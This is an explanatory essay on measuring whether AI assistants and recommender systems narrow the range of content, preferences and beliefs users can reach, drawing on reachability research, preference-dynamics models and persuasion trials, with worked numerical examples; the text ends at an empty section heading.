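# Measuring whether AI assistants narrow the range of beliefs users can reach

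## What it means for a belief to be within a user's reach

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show to a particular person. Film and music services, online shops and video platforms all use one. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) describes the common design as two steps. The software first uses past behaviour, such as star ratings or the share of a video the user watched, to give each item a score for each user. The score is often a prediction of how the user would rate the item. A selection rule then chooses an item based on the scores. It may always take the top item, or it may draw at random with better odds for higher scores. When the user watches or rates something new, the scores change, and the next selection can change with them. *Recommendations and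 User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) cites a figure of over 70% of YouTube views coming from recommended videos.

A conversational assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The user can type any message, whereas a recommender takes only a rating or a click, and the assistant writes a new reply each time instead of choosing an item from a catalogue.

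Regular use of an assistant may widen or narrow the set of beliefs a person could come to hold, and a very large number of people use one. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. The number of distinct people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's published method from 2025 counts logins and, for visitors who do not log in, browser cookies, so one person with two accounts or two devices can count twice. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* lists the leading uses as practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, and its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* also mentions advice and complex decisions. These categories are too broad to show how many messages concern topics people disagree about.

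People also use AI assistants more over time, which matters for any effect that builds up through repetition. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, in a 0.1% sample of accounts, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The sample excludes accounts that sent no messages in the first 28 days, so the figures cover only people who began using ChatGPT soon after signing up.

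### Content, preferences and beliefs

Content is what a system shows a person, a preference is what the person likes or wants, and a belief is something the person takes to be true. The three often align, but they can differ. For example, a resident of a town debating a tram line might watch ten videos arguing that trams never reduce traffic, enjoy every one of them, and still think that this tram would reduce traffic.

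Recommender research mostly deals with content and preferences, because a platform can log what it showed and what people clicked. It can't log beliefs this way, so researchers have to ask people about them. Many opinions also combine beliefs with preferences. For example, "The town should build the tram" combines a belief about traffic with a preference about how to spend public money, and a person can change their mind about the tram if either one changes. Persuasion studies commonly ask people how much they agree with policy statements like this, so their results are only a rough measure of beliefs.

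### The reachable set

Suppose a traveller at a railway station has a ticket that runs out in three hours. The traveller's reachable set is all the stations that at least one sequence of trains can get them to in time. More generally, a reachable set is everything that some allowed sequence of inputs can bring a system to from a given starting point. The traveller's set depends on where they start, which trains run and how long the ticket lasts, but not on where they want to go. If the railway closes a branch line, the set shrinks even for a traveller who would never have taken that line.

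Dean and colleagues drew the idea from formal verification and the analysis of dynamical systems. Engineers in those fields ask, for instance, whether any sequence of button presses could open a lift's doors between floors. For a recommender system, the question is which items a user could get it to show by changing what they tell it.

A user moves from one belief to another through a loop. The user sends a message, the assistant answers, the user's belief may change, and the changed belief shapes the next message. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that a tram would cut traffic in his town. He asks why trams fail to cut traffic. The assistant lists reasons, his estimate drops to 35%, and he next asks about cheaper alternatives. If he had first asked for the best evidence that trams work, his estimate might have risen to 50%, and he might have gone on to ask about routes. He could have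 reached either estimate at the start, but his first question made 50% much harder to reach.

The answer range is the set of positions and claims a user can get from an assistant by sending messages they could plausibly send. The reachable belief range is the set of beliefs the user could come to hold within a stated time by using the assistant, given where the user starts. A wide answer range does not guarantee a wide reachable belief range. For example, the assistant may write an excellent case for the tram, but Ben may read it and reject it.

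The word "plausibly" matters because almost any assistant will write an argument for almost any ordinary position if the user dictates the position first. If every possible message were allowed, nearly every assistant would have a huge answer range, and we would learn very little from the measure. Counting only messages that Ben might really send makes the measure informative, but it requires knowing something about Ben.

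### Three quantities that can move separately

Arguments about AI and opinion often confuse a user's current belief, the range of beliefs that user could reach, and the spread of beliefs across a population. An invented example shows the difference. Four residents each estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that the tram would cut traffic. The brackets give the beliefs each resident could reach within a month of using the assistant. The last column gives the standard deviation of the four estimates, which is roughly their typical distance from the average.

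| Situation | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 (10–40) | 40 (30–70) | 60 (30–70) | 80 (60–90) | 22.4 |
| Ben and Chloe trade views | 20 (10–40) | 60 (30–70) | 40 (30–70) | 80 (60–90) | 22.4 |
| The assistant begins to echo each user | 20 (15–25) | 40 (35–45) | 60 (55–65) | 80 (75–85) | 22.4 |
| Ana and Dev leave town | – | 40 (30–70) | 60 (30–70) | – | 10.0 |
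| The assistant offers everyone both cases | 44 (10–90) | 48 (10–90) | 52 (10–90) | 56 (10–90) | 4.5 |
| Three months of echoing | 5 (0–10) | 35 (30–40) | 65 (60–70) | 95 (90–100) | 33.5 |

If Ben and Chloe trade views, each changes their mind by 20 points, but nobody's range moves and the spread stays the same. If an update makes the assistant echo whatever each user already thinks, all four ranges shrink on the first day, before anyone has used it. A survey of the users' beliefs that evening would show no change. If Ana and Dev leave town, the spread falls by more than half, although no one has changed their mind or lost any options. This can happen only when the group's membership changes, because the spread is calculated from current beliefs and, in a fixed group, cannot move unless somebody's belief does.

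The row in which the assistant offers everyone both cases is the most likely to mislead an observer, because the residents' beliefs converge even though each resident can reach a wider range of them. The assistant gives the same even-handed summary to anyone who asks about the tram, and makes the strongest case for either side on request. Most people ask the plain question, read the summary and end up near the middle, so the spread drops from 22.4 to 4.5. But each of the four residents could now reach anywhere from 10 to 90, whereas before none of them had a range wider than 40 points.

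Three months of echoing give the opposite result. Residents drift towards the end of the scale they already leaned to, and disagreement in the town grows while each resident has a range of only ten points. A range also needs a stated time period, because an echoing assistant that lets Ana move five points a month still lets her get from 20 to 5 in three months.

A range is wide or narrow only relative to a baseline, so the choice of baseline can decide the result. Dean and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found that personalisation on the internet had a limited effect on political polarisation, and even increased the diversity of what people consumed. Those studies compared personalised services with cable news or well-known publishers, a baseline that makes less sense once algorithms sort nearly everything people read. The same problem arises with an assistant, because Ana's range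 with it could be wider than her range with the local newspaper but narrower than her range with a search engine.

### Who is steering

The definition of a reachable set doesn't specify who chooses the inputs. In the recommender work, the user chooses them while the system's rules stay fixed, and the analysis examines what the user could make the system produce. Curmei and colleagues view this influence "in a positive light" and contrast their stance with research on robust machine learning, which tries to prevent strategic manipulation of a model's inputs.

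A user and an assistant can each influence where a conversation goes. Ben steers the assistant when he asks for the opposing case, tells it to drop the caveats or questions a source. What the assistant mentions first, what it leaves out, how confident it sounds and which follow-up it suggests can all steer Ben, even if nobody at the company intends it.

Two sets of beliefs can be computed for a user. The first contains the beliefs the user could end up with by sending different messages to the same assistant. The second contains the beliefs the assistant could lead the user to by varying its answers while the user's habits stay fixed. An assistant persuasive enough to talk the user into anything would make the second set enormous, but few people would call that freedom for the user. The reachable belief range is a set of the first kind, because it varies what the user does. Even so, a wide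 range can partly reflect how easily the user gives way to a confident answer, and width alone doesn't distinguish this from the user's control over what they come to believe. Whether a narrower range would be harmful is a separate question.

### Possible and likely

Something can be within reach and still almost never happen. Suppose a listener has a 1% chance of hearing a certain jazz recording as the next recommendation, and could raise that chance to 40%, the highest achievable, by re-rating ten old songs. If only 2% of listeners would ever do this, the average chance across all of them is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.8%. The system permits a 40% chance, but the average is much lower because few listeners would re-rate their songs.

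Curmei and colleagues use the highest achievable chance because an expected chance requires a model of how users act, and any mistake in that model affects the result. The highest chance requires only a list of the actions that the interface allows. Because it is an upper bound, a low value means that the system itself is limiting the user, and users' laziness or lack of curiosity can't explain it. Dean and colleagues partly account for likelihood by assigning a difficulty to each change a user might make, so an item that takes one altered rating to reach counts as easier to reach than one that takes thirty.

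We can measure what a recommender lets users reach without modelling people, because an item counts as reached once it appears on the screen. For a belief to be reached, the user also has to accept it, and a list of permitted actions can't show whether Ben finds an argument convincing. Any estimate of the range of beliefs users can reach therefore needs some account of how people respond to what they read, even if it assumes nothing about what they choose to ask.

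One successful attempt is enough to show that an outcome is possible, but even a thousand failures don't show that it is impossible. Sampling a system whose workings are hidden therefore gives only a lower bound on what users can reach, which is why Dean and colleagues preferred to analyse their models mathematically.

### How to read a persuasion trial

Most of the direct evidence on how assistants change minds comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average, and compare them afterwards. Suppose 500 people talk with an assistant that argues for the tram, and another 500 talk with it about cooking. Everyone then rates from 0 to 100 how likely the tram is to cut traffic. The tram group averages 55 and the cooking group 50. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, the effect is 5 divided by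 25, or 0.2 SD. If ratings also follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Because the groups can differ by chance, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way.

Dividing by the standard deviation lets readers compare trials that used different scales, but it makes the result depend on the people in the sample. The same 5 points would be 0.5 SD in a group whose ratings had a standard deviation of only 10. An average shift of 5 points could also mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in five moved 25 points and the rest stayed put, and these imply very different ranges for individual users. Because the researchers decided what the assistant would argue, the trial measures only how far people moved toward a single position chosen for them.

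## How recommender research measures what a user can get shown

Online shops and film sites often list related items on each item's page, so a visitor can move through the catalogue by clicking. In *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems*, Lamprecht, Strohmaier and Helic (2015) studied such lists for 3,640 films and 3,640 books as networks, in which each recommendation is a one-way link from one item to another. Between 20% and 40% of the items lay outside the largest group in which a visitor could get from any item to any other. Most of these outlying items linked into the group, but nothing in the group linked back, so a visitor could usually find them only by searching. Routes within the group were often long. With five links per page, simulated visitors who looked for one particular item and always followed the most promising link found only 2–6% of their targets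 within 50 steps. Replacing the weakest link on each page with a less obvious one enlarged the connected group.

Every visitor to these simulated sites saw the same lists. A personalised recommender changes its lists when a user rates something, so the paths between items change as the user moves through the site. Dean and colleagues analysed this harder case.

### How ratings move a user

They concentrated on matrix factorisation, a common method that gives every user and every item a vector, or list of numbers. The length of the list is the model's dimension. To predict a rating, the software multiplies the user's vector and the item's vector entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. For a user at (2, 1) and a film at (0.5, 1), the predicted rating is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. During training, the software adjusts all the vectors until the dot products are close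 to the ratings people have given. The entries have no labels, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for.

When a user changes a rating, the software looks for the user vector that best fits the new set of ratings, and it leaves the item vectors where they are. The user moves, in effect, through a fixed landscape of items. For a given user and item i, the reachability problem is then:

minimise the cost of changing the old ratings into new ones, over all changes the interface allows, subject to item i being among the recommendations.

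An item is out of a user's reach if no allowed change to their ratings would get it recommended to them. Recourse is the share of unseen items that a user can get recommended by changing ratings they control. Availability is the share of items that at least one user can get recommended.

Which items a user can get shown depends on what the interface allows. Dean and colleagues considered history edits, where the user re-rates past items, and reactions, where the user rates a new batch of recommendations and the old ratings stay the same. They measure the difficulty of a history edit by the distance between the old and new ratings. For a reaction, they use the distance between the user's rating and the model's prediction, so a rating far from the prediction counts as difficult. They concede that this perhaps relies too much on the model to define what is hard for a person.

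### Why some items can never rank first

Suppose Mia has rated two films. Film X has the vector (1, 0), and she gave it three stars. Film Y has the vector (0, 1), and she gave it four and a half. The model subtracts three from each rating, so her ratings become 0 and 1.5, and the vector that fits them exactly is (0, 1.5). Of the four films she has not seen, the recommender shows only the one with the highest score.

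| Unseen film | Vector | Score now | Score if X gets 5 stars | Score if X and Y get 1 star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | **2** | −2 |
| B | (0, 1) | **1.5** | 1.5 | −2 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | −3.5 | **4** |
| D | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Mia gets film B, and she can get A by raising her rating of X to five stars. If the interface lets her change only that rating, she can't get C, because she would have to rate X below zero stars. Her recourse is then two films out of four, or 50%. If she can also re-rate Y, she can get C by giving X and Y one star each, and her recourse rises to 75%.

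No ratings can raise D's score above those of all the other films. D's vector equals 0.4 times A's plus 0.4 times B's plus 0.2 times C's, so its score is always the same weighted average of their scores. In the "score now" column, for example, 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = 0.3. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so at least one of the other films always scores at least as high as D. This holds even for a user whose vector is (0.2, 0.2), the same as D's. For that user, A and B each score 0.2 and D scores only 0.08.

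The general result uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of a group of points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. (The main text of the 2019 paper prints "at most 1", but its proof and the 2021 paper use exactly 1.) In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. Its corners, or vertices, are the points that aren't weighted averages of the others. Here A, B and C are the corners of a triangle and D lies inside it. Dean and colleagues proved that a recommender of this kind can show only the corners if it shows only the top item. The argument for D rules out every item that isn't a corner. Every corner can be shown because a straight line can separate it from all the other points, and a user whose vector points across that line, towards the corner, will see that item first.

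D might be a film that most people would quite like. It loses because there is always something that fits a given user better, at least according to the model. Several ordinary features of real systems can rescue it:

- Many models add a constant to each item's score to reflect how well people like it in general. D can rank first if its constant is larger than the same weighted average (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) of the other films' constants.
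- If the recommender shows two films at a time, D can take second place. A user at (2, 0) gets A and then D.
- If Mia watches A and it leaves the pool, D becomes a corner of what remains. Dean and colleagues therefore used longer lists as a rough stand-in for what a user could see over time.

They also proved that a user can reach every available item if the user can edit as many independent ratings as the model has dimensions and set each to any number. Mia needed two ratings in two dimensions. With 512 dimensions, she would need 512 ratings of sufficiently different films. The average size of the rating changes needed to reach an item also has an upper limit. That limit is higher when the user's vector lies far from most items or when the films the user can rate resemble one another.

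### The first audits

Checking every item exactly takes a great deal of computation once the recommender shows several at a time. Dean and colleagues instead checked whether an imaginary user with the same vector as the item would see it in the list. An item can fail this check and still be available to another user, so their availability figures are lower bounds.

They ran this check on MovieLens 10M, a set of about 10 million ratings that 71,567 users of a film recommendation site gave to 10,681 films. With 16 dimensions, about 60% of the films were available to users who had rated fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99% were. The films that failed the check had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than those that passed, although the two groups overlapped. If a service never shows a film, fewer people will rate it, and a model that keeps learning from its users could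 push the film further out of reach. Dean and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. On data from the music service Last.fm, with 992 listeners and 23,835 artists, small models left an even larger share of artists unavailable, and the link between availability and popularity was weaker.

The experiment measured recourse for 100 random users and the 1,000 most-rated films. When users could edit their history, those with longer histories could reach more films, up to a plateau that was higher for large models but took a longer history to reach. When users could only react to five new films, small models gave more recourse, because five ratings give a user more control over a 16-dimensional model than a 512-dimensional one. A larger model can therefore make nearly the whole catalogue available in principle and still leave a user with few ratings less able to reach it than a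 smaller model would.

Five random films also gave users slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings, and this held for every model size. A likely reason is that the top predictions resemble one another, so rating them moves the user in fewer directions.

### When the recommender picks at random

Many recommenders leave something to chance. Curmei and colleagues extended the analysis to the softmax rule, under which

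chance of item i = exp(β × score of i) ÷ the sum of exp(β × score of j) over all candidate items j.

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. At β = 0, every item has the same chance of being picked. As β grows, the rule comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring item.

Every item now has some chance of appearing, so asking only whether a user can reach it makes little sense. Curmei and colleagues instead compute maximum reachability, which is the highest probability of being shown a given item that a user can achieve through any allowed action. They divide it by the item's probability of being shown without that action and call the ratio lift. The table applies both measures to Mia, assuming she can change only her rating of film X.

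| Film | β | Chance now | Best chance | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 14% | 53% | 3.7 |
| A | 4 | 0.25% | 88% | 357 |
| D | 1 | 19% | 19% | 1.0 |
| D | 4 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.0 |

Less randomness helps Mia get A, which she can bring to the top, but leaves her almost no chance of getting D, which she can't. Curmei and colleagues proved that, in general, as β grows, the best chance approaches 100% for items the user can rank first and zero for the rest. A high lift can be misleading. In the table, A's lift of 357 at β = 4 comes mostly from a tiny starting chance, and its best chance is less than twice what it was at β = 1.

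Mia's fixed rating of Y limits where her vector can go. If a user's vector could take any value, the user could bring the chance of seeing any one of A, B and C as close to 100% as they liked. At (10, 0), for instance, the chance of seeing A is 99.96% when β = 1. But the chance of seeing D could never exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 1/(0.4^0.4 × 0.4^0.4 × 0.2^0.2)), or about 25.8%. This ceiling follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, because D's score is a weighted average of the other three. When β = 1, the user reaches this ceiling at about (0.23, 0.23), where A and B have a 30% chance each and C has 15%. The ceiling is the same for every β above zero, because the user could offset a larger β by moving closer to (0, 0).

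Finding the best ratings is a manageable calculation. Maximising an item's chance is the same as minimising

log(the sum of exp(β × score of j) over all j) − β × score of i.

The scores change in proportion to the ratings, so this expression is convex, or bowl-shaped, and any minimum a solver finds is the lowest one. Curmei and colleagues used a desktop computer to find the minimum in less than a second for each pair of user and film in a matrix factorisation model.

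Two measures summarize these best chances, one for each user and one for each item. A user's discovery is the share of candidate items that the user could raise above some threshold, usually the chance each item would have if the recommender picked uniformly at random. An item's availability, in this random setting, is its average chance of being recommended across users. Both measures can use either current chances or best chances. The usual discovery threshold is lenient. With four films it is 25%, so film D would count as discoverable for a user with complete freedom, who could raise its chance to 25.8%.

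### Accuracy does not have to suffer

A company might object that some films are out of reach because the model is accurate, and that opening up the catalogue would make predictions worse. Curmei and colleagues answered with a construction that adds one dimension to any matrix factorisation model. In the four-film example, C has the longest vector, with a length of √2. Give each film a third entry that brings its length up to √2 as well:

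- A becomes (1, 0, 1).
- B becomes (0, 1, 1).
- C becomes (−1, −1, 0).
- D becomes (0.2, 0.2, 1.39).

If every user then gets a third entry of 0, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. But the films now lie on the surface of a sphere, and no point on a sphere is an average of other points on it, so all four films have become corners. A user who moved to (0, 0, 1) would give D a score of 1.39, A and B a score of 1, and C a score of 0.

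A user can reach every point in the new space only if they control at least one more rating than the original model had dimensions, the films they rate differ enough, and the ratings can take any value. A scale from one to five stars may be too narrow. The proof also covers only the predictions made before users change their ratings. Once users have moved along the new dimension, the enlarged model will predict different ratings from the original, with no guarantee that they are accurate. The construction therefore refutes the claim that accuracy and reachability must conflict, but it doesn't show how to build a better recommender.

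### Popularity in the best case

Curmei and colleagues then used the best chances to study the source of popularity bias. If popular films still dominate when every user acts in the best possible way, user behaviour can't fully explain the bias.

The audit covered three datasets: MovieLens 1M, with 6,040 users and 3,706 films; a Last.fm sample, with 13,698 listeners and 20,109 artists; and MIND, which has click records from 50,000 Microsoft News readers choosing among 247 news subcategories. Users could rate the ten items the recommender would have shown next. Besides matrix factorisation, the audit included a neighbourhood model, which predicts a user's rating of a film by averaging the user's ratings of similar films. The table gives rank correlations between an item's average rating and its availability. A value of 1 would mean the better-rated item always has the higher chance of appearing,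 and 0 would mean no such pattern.

| Dataset | Model | With current chances | With best chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | Neighbourhood | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MovieLens 1M | Matrix factorisation | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MIND | Matrix factorisation | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Last.fm | Matrix factorisation | 0.67 | 0.15 |

(For matrix factorisation on MovieLens, the paper's appendix prints slightly lower values, 0.83 and 0.50.)

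With the neighbourhood model, then, even ideal behaviour barely reduces the bias. Curmei and colleagues call the bias unavoidable, but that is too strong, because it depends on the interface as well as the model. The next ten films up for recommendation tend to be similar to one another, and in a neighbourhood model a rating affects only similar films, so rating these ten gives users very little control over what they are recommended. When users could re-rate ten random films from their history instead, the correlation largely disappeared. A company could therefore reduce the bias by inviting people to revisit old ratings. The result also depends on how popularity is defined, since Curmei and colleagues saw no clear bias when they used the number of ratings instead of the average rating.

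They found less of a pattern among users. On MovieLens, people who had rated more films had somewhat higher discovery, with a correlation of at most 0.53, but there was almost no such link among news readers. Discovery did not differ noticeably between men and women.

### More than one round

Both papers measure a single round, in which the user acts once and the recommender responds. Both also keep the item vectors fixed, although a real service retrains its model as ratings come in. To have the best chance of being shown an item, a user would need to know the model well enough to choose the ideal ratings.

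Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, extended maximum reachability to several rounds. Their future-k reachability is the best chance a user can have of seeing an item after k rounds by choosing how to rate each recommendation as it arrives. Past-k reachability measures what the recommender would show today if the user had seen the same items over the last k rounds but rated them differently. If someone now sees only cookery videos, this can help show whether different ratings of the earlier videos would have led the system to offer other things.

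On MovieLens 1M, users could achieve more in five rounds than in one, and more with matrix factorisation than with a recurrent neural network, which reads the ratings in order. Sharma and colleagues still kept the item vectors fixed when computing a user's reach under matrix factorisation. Their results on randomness look like Mia's. At β = 5 they saw lifts in the thousands, while at β = 0.8 most were barely above 1. They conclude the reverse, that more randomness increases reachability, but their measurements don't support this.

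The researchers also measured how much one user's ratings could change what another user sees. With matrix factorisation, most users could change what a given other user saw either almost completely or hardly at all. A person's reachable set can therefore change because of what strangers do, even if the person does nothing.

These calculations require access to the recommender, or at least the ability to query it and read off probabilities. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, worked from the outside, using programs built on language models to act as users and click on recommendations to bring up films or products of a chosen type. After 20 rounds on MovieLens, the programs had found only 6.8% of the 44 film-noir titles. Something besides scarcity also limited them, since they found 19.6% of war films but only 6.4% of romances, a much larger genre. Shifting the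 recommendations toward a new interest was easier than finding individual titles. When a simulated user started with a strong preference opposed to the target, the recommendations reversed after about nine rounds.

With 200 rounds, the best method levelled off at about 55% of the target items. Like any result of sampling from the outside, this is a lower bound on what anyone can find in the system, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a strict upper bound. The share found depends heavily on the searchers. In their tests with one of the recommenders, 100 programs clicking at random found 43% of the targets in 20 rounds, while 26 carefully trained ones found 27%. Both percentages combine what many simulated users found, so a single person would reach less.

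### Asking in words

Users of some newer recommenders can type what they want. *SteerEval* (2026) uses "steerability" to mean a user's ability to control a system, whether by revising past ratings or by editing a written description of their tastes. It adds that steering should ideally take little effort. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a system that scores each film partly on how well it fits a typed request, and tested it with a reachability experiment modelled on the two earlier papers. They picked random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make the first user's top ten recommendations resemble the second user's. Filters for genre and decade closed most of the gap when the two lists started far apart. Adding up to three typed requests cut the remaining distance by 30–45%.

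A language model wrote those requests with access to the target list, an advantage no real user has. Carroll and colleagues therefore also recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 with typed requests and filters, and at 4.4 with filters alone. They reported about the same effort either way. Outside such studies, people seldom use the controls that platforms offer, and according to earlier research that Carroll and colleagues cite, those controls often have little effect when people do use them.

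Recommenders that accept typed requests are more like conversational assistants, but reachability still measures only what appears on the screen, not what the user comes to believe. It also treats the user's goal as fixed, although what a person watches along the way may change what they want.

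## How models describe preferences that change with exposure

In the reachability calculations, a user's vector is the software's estimate of their taste, and it changes only when the user rates something. A model of preference dynamics represents the taste itself as a vector, with a rule for how that vector changes after each exposure. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analysed a rule simple enough to work through by hand.

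### The update rule

The person and the item both have vectors of length 1, so only the directions matter. Their dot product is the person's affinity for the item, which runs from −1 (complete dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). To find the person's new vector after they watch the item, compute

old vector + step size × affinity × item's vector

and rescale the result to length 1. The step size is a positive number that sets how far one exposure moves a person. If the affinity is positive, the person moves towards the item, and if it is negative, the person moves away. The term for this pattern is biased assimilation: people move towards content they already agree with and away from content they disagree with.

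Suppose Noor's vector is (0.6, 0.8), where the first entry is her liking for cooking shows and the second her liking for crime dramas. A service shows her a cooking show with the vector (1, 0), and her step size is 0.1. Her affinity for the show is 0.6, so the rule adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to her first entry and gives (0.66, 0.8). That vector has a length of 1.037, and dividing by the length gives (0.636, 0.771). If the service keeps showing her the same thing, her taste changes quickly:

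| Cooking shows watched | Liking for cooking | Liking for crime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.997 | 0.08 |

Noor nearly loses her taste for crime dramas without watching any, because the rescaling gives everyone the same total amount of interest to divide up. Hązła, Jin and colleagues first proposed this rule in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019). They call the fixed total a "budget of importance" and think it is a natural assumption. But it means that nobody in the model can become keener on one thing without becoming less keen on something else, so the rescaling itself causes part of the narrowing.

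The ratio of Noor's crime entry to her cooking entry starts at 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33, and each exposure divides it by 1.1. In general, after t exposures to the same item, the quantity 1/affinity² − 1 has shrunk by a factor of (1 + step size)^(−2t). For Noor it starts at 1.78, and after ten exposures it is 1.78 × 1.1^(−20) = 0.264, which corresponds to an affinity of 0.89. (Dean and Morgenstern's proof has this exponent, but the formula displayed in their proposition leaves out the 2 and would give 0.77.)

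Dean and Morgenstern also consider people whose preferences become harder to change as they watch more. If Noor's step size starts at 1/10 and then falls to 1/11, 1/12 and so on, she approaches the same end point more slowly, with her affinity reaching 0.83 after ten exposures and 0.95 after thirty.

### Two camps from the same messages

Hązła and colleagues designed their version with political campaigns and advertising in mind. Each entry of a person's vector is an opinion on one topic, and everyone receives the same messages. They proved that if the messages point in random directions, any two people almost surely end up in full agreement or complete opposition. On average, the angle between two people's vectors stays the same after each message, but it keeps fluctuating until it settles at 0° or 180°. Two people who start 60° apart have a two-in-three chance of ending up in agreement,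 because only those odds keep the average at 60°.

A population that starts with opinions spread evenly in all directions splits into two opposite camps of about equal size. Each new message shifts both camps, so each person's opinion never stops changing, even as the variety in the population disappears.

Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, proved that the split also occurs in several variants, including one where people influence one another. Alidou, Baligács and Hazła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, proved it for a related model of people exchanging opinions on any number of topics. But Gaitonde and colleagues also showed that almost no starting arrangement leads to a permanent split if the messages all lie at right angles to one another, as a message purely about cooking and one purely about crime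 do. In that case, people are close to a split most of the time but keep drifting out of it.

The rule also implies that a message and its exact opposite have the same effect. Someone with an affinity of 0.6 for an argument has an affinity of −0.6 for the reverse argument, and moving away from the reverse argument means moving towards the original. Hązła and colleagues defend this with a social media experiment in which exposure to opposing opinions made people's beliefs more polarised, but they acknowledge other research in which exposure to conflicting views reduced polarisation. If the rule held for users of an AI assistant, asking for the opposite case would only harden their opinions. Trials of AI persuasion can test this prediction.

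### What a person could come to like

Suppose the catalogue also contains a crime drama with the vector (0, 1), and Noor can watch either programme each time. The table gives the lowest and highest values that her liking for cooking shows could reach.

| Step size | After 10 programmes | After 30 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 to 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.997 |

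These are the ranges of taste, rather than belief, that Noor can reach. The range is much wider with the larger step size, but only because each programme changes Noor's taste more.

Noor can also undo any change. If she watches ten cooking shows and then ten crime dramas, both entries grow by the same factor, and rescaling returns her taste to exactly (0.6, 0.8). If the service showed only cooking shows, her taste could still change, but she couldn't reverse the change. Under this rule, how far her taste can move depends heavily on what the service shows.

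Noor can't develop some tastes, whatever order she watches the programmes in. Her vector is always a combination of her starting vector and the items she has seen, so it stays within what mathematicians call their span. If her vector had a third entry for football that started at zero, no number of cooking shows or crime dramas would change it. Repeating a single item also never turns a like into a dislike, or the reverse, because each exposure multiplies her affinity for that item by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged.

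Exposure to one item can change a user's affinity for another from negative to positive. Suppose Omar, with the vector (−0.6, 0.8), dislikes cooking shows but enjoys crime dramas. Watching sixteen cooking shows would lower his affinity for them from −0.60 to −0.96. But he has an affinity of 0.28 for a crime drama set in a restaurant kitchen, with the vector (0.6, 0.8). If he watches sixteen episodes of that instead, he starts to like cooking shows. Hązła and colleagues argue that much real persuasion works this way, by linking a new idea to something the listener already accepts.

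In Dean and Morgenstern's analysis, the recommender picks every item and the person never turns one down. In that setting, the same ranges would describe where the service could lead Noor rather than what she could choose.

### High ratings and steady preferences

High ratings are almost trivial for a service to get under this rule. Dean and Morgenstern measure its performance by regret, the total amount by which affinities fall short of a perfect 1. If the service shows Noor only cooking shows, the regret is 0.40 for the first, 0.36 for the second and less for each one after that, and the total never exceeds about 3.2. Starting with the crime drama, which she likes more, would lower the total, but the difference hardly matters in the long run.

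The service only needs to find something a user likes a little and repeat it. If her tastes are unknown, it can show one of two suitably different items for a while, record her reactions and then commit to one of them. This method's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. A service can get excellent ratings while learning very little about its users, because their tastes adapt to what it shows them.

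If each user gets the available item closest to their taste, the tastes of everyone near a given item end up matching that item's vector. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. A catalogue of twenty items would leave at most twenty distinct tastes, though these could still cover the whole range. In Hązła and colleagues' model, by contrast, the population has only two positions at a time, but individuals keep moving.

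Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose a different goal, stationary preferences, and score the service on how closely a person's current vector matches their starting one. Always showing the closest item fails this goal unless the item matches the starting vector exactly. If the closest item lies 30° from Noor's starting vector, her taste ends up 30° away from where it began. If a second item lies 30° away on the other side, showing each at random half the time works better, because the two pulls cancel on average. This works for any such pair less than 45° from her starting vector. At wider angles, her taste drifts to one side by chance.

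They proved that a mix of this kind keeps the person near the starting point with high probability if step sizes shrink over time and the catalogue is varied enough. The service must also measure the person's initial taste, but each item it shows to do so changes that taste. Dean and Morgenstern showed that varied enough recommendations can still reveal the starting vector in principle, but they left a practical method for noisy data to later work.

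Steady preferences may not be a good goal. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that people routinely change their preferences, and say they don't want a system that actively tries to prevent this. A service that kept Noor's preferences completely stationary would leave her with a range of a single point, unless she could overrule it.

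### Rules with different predictions

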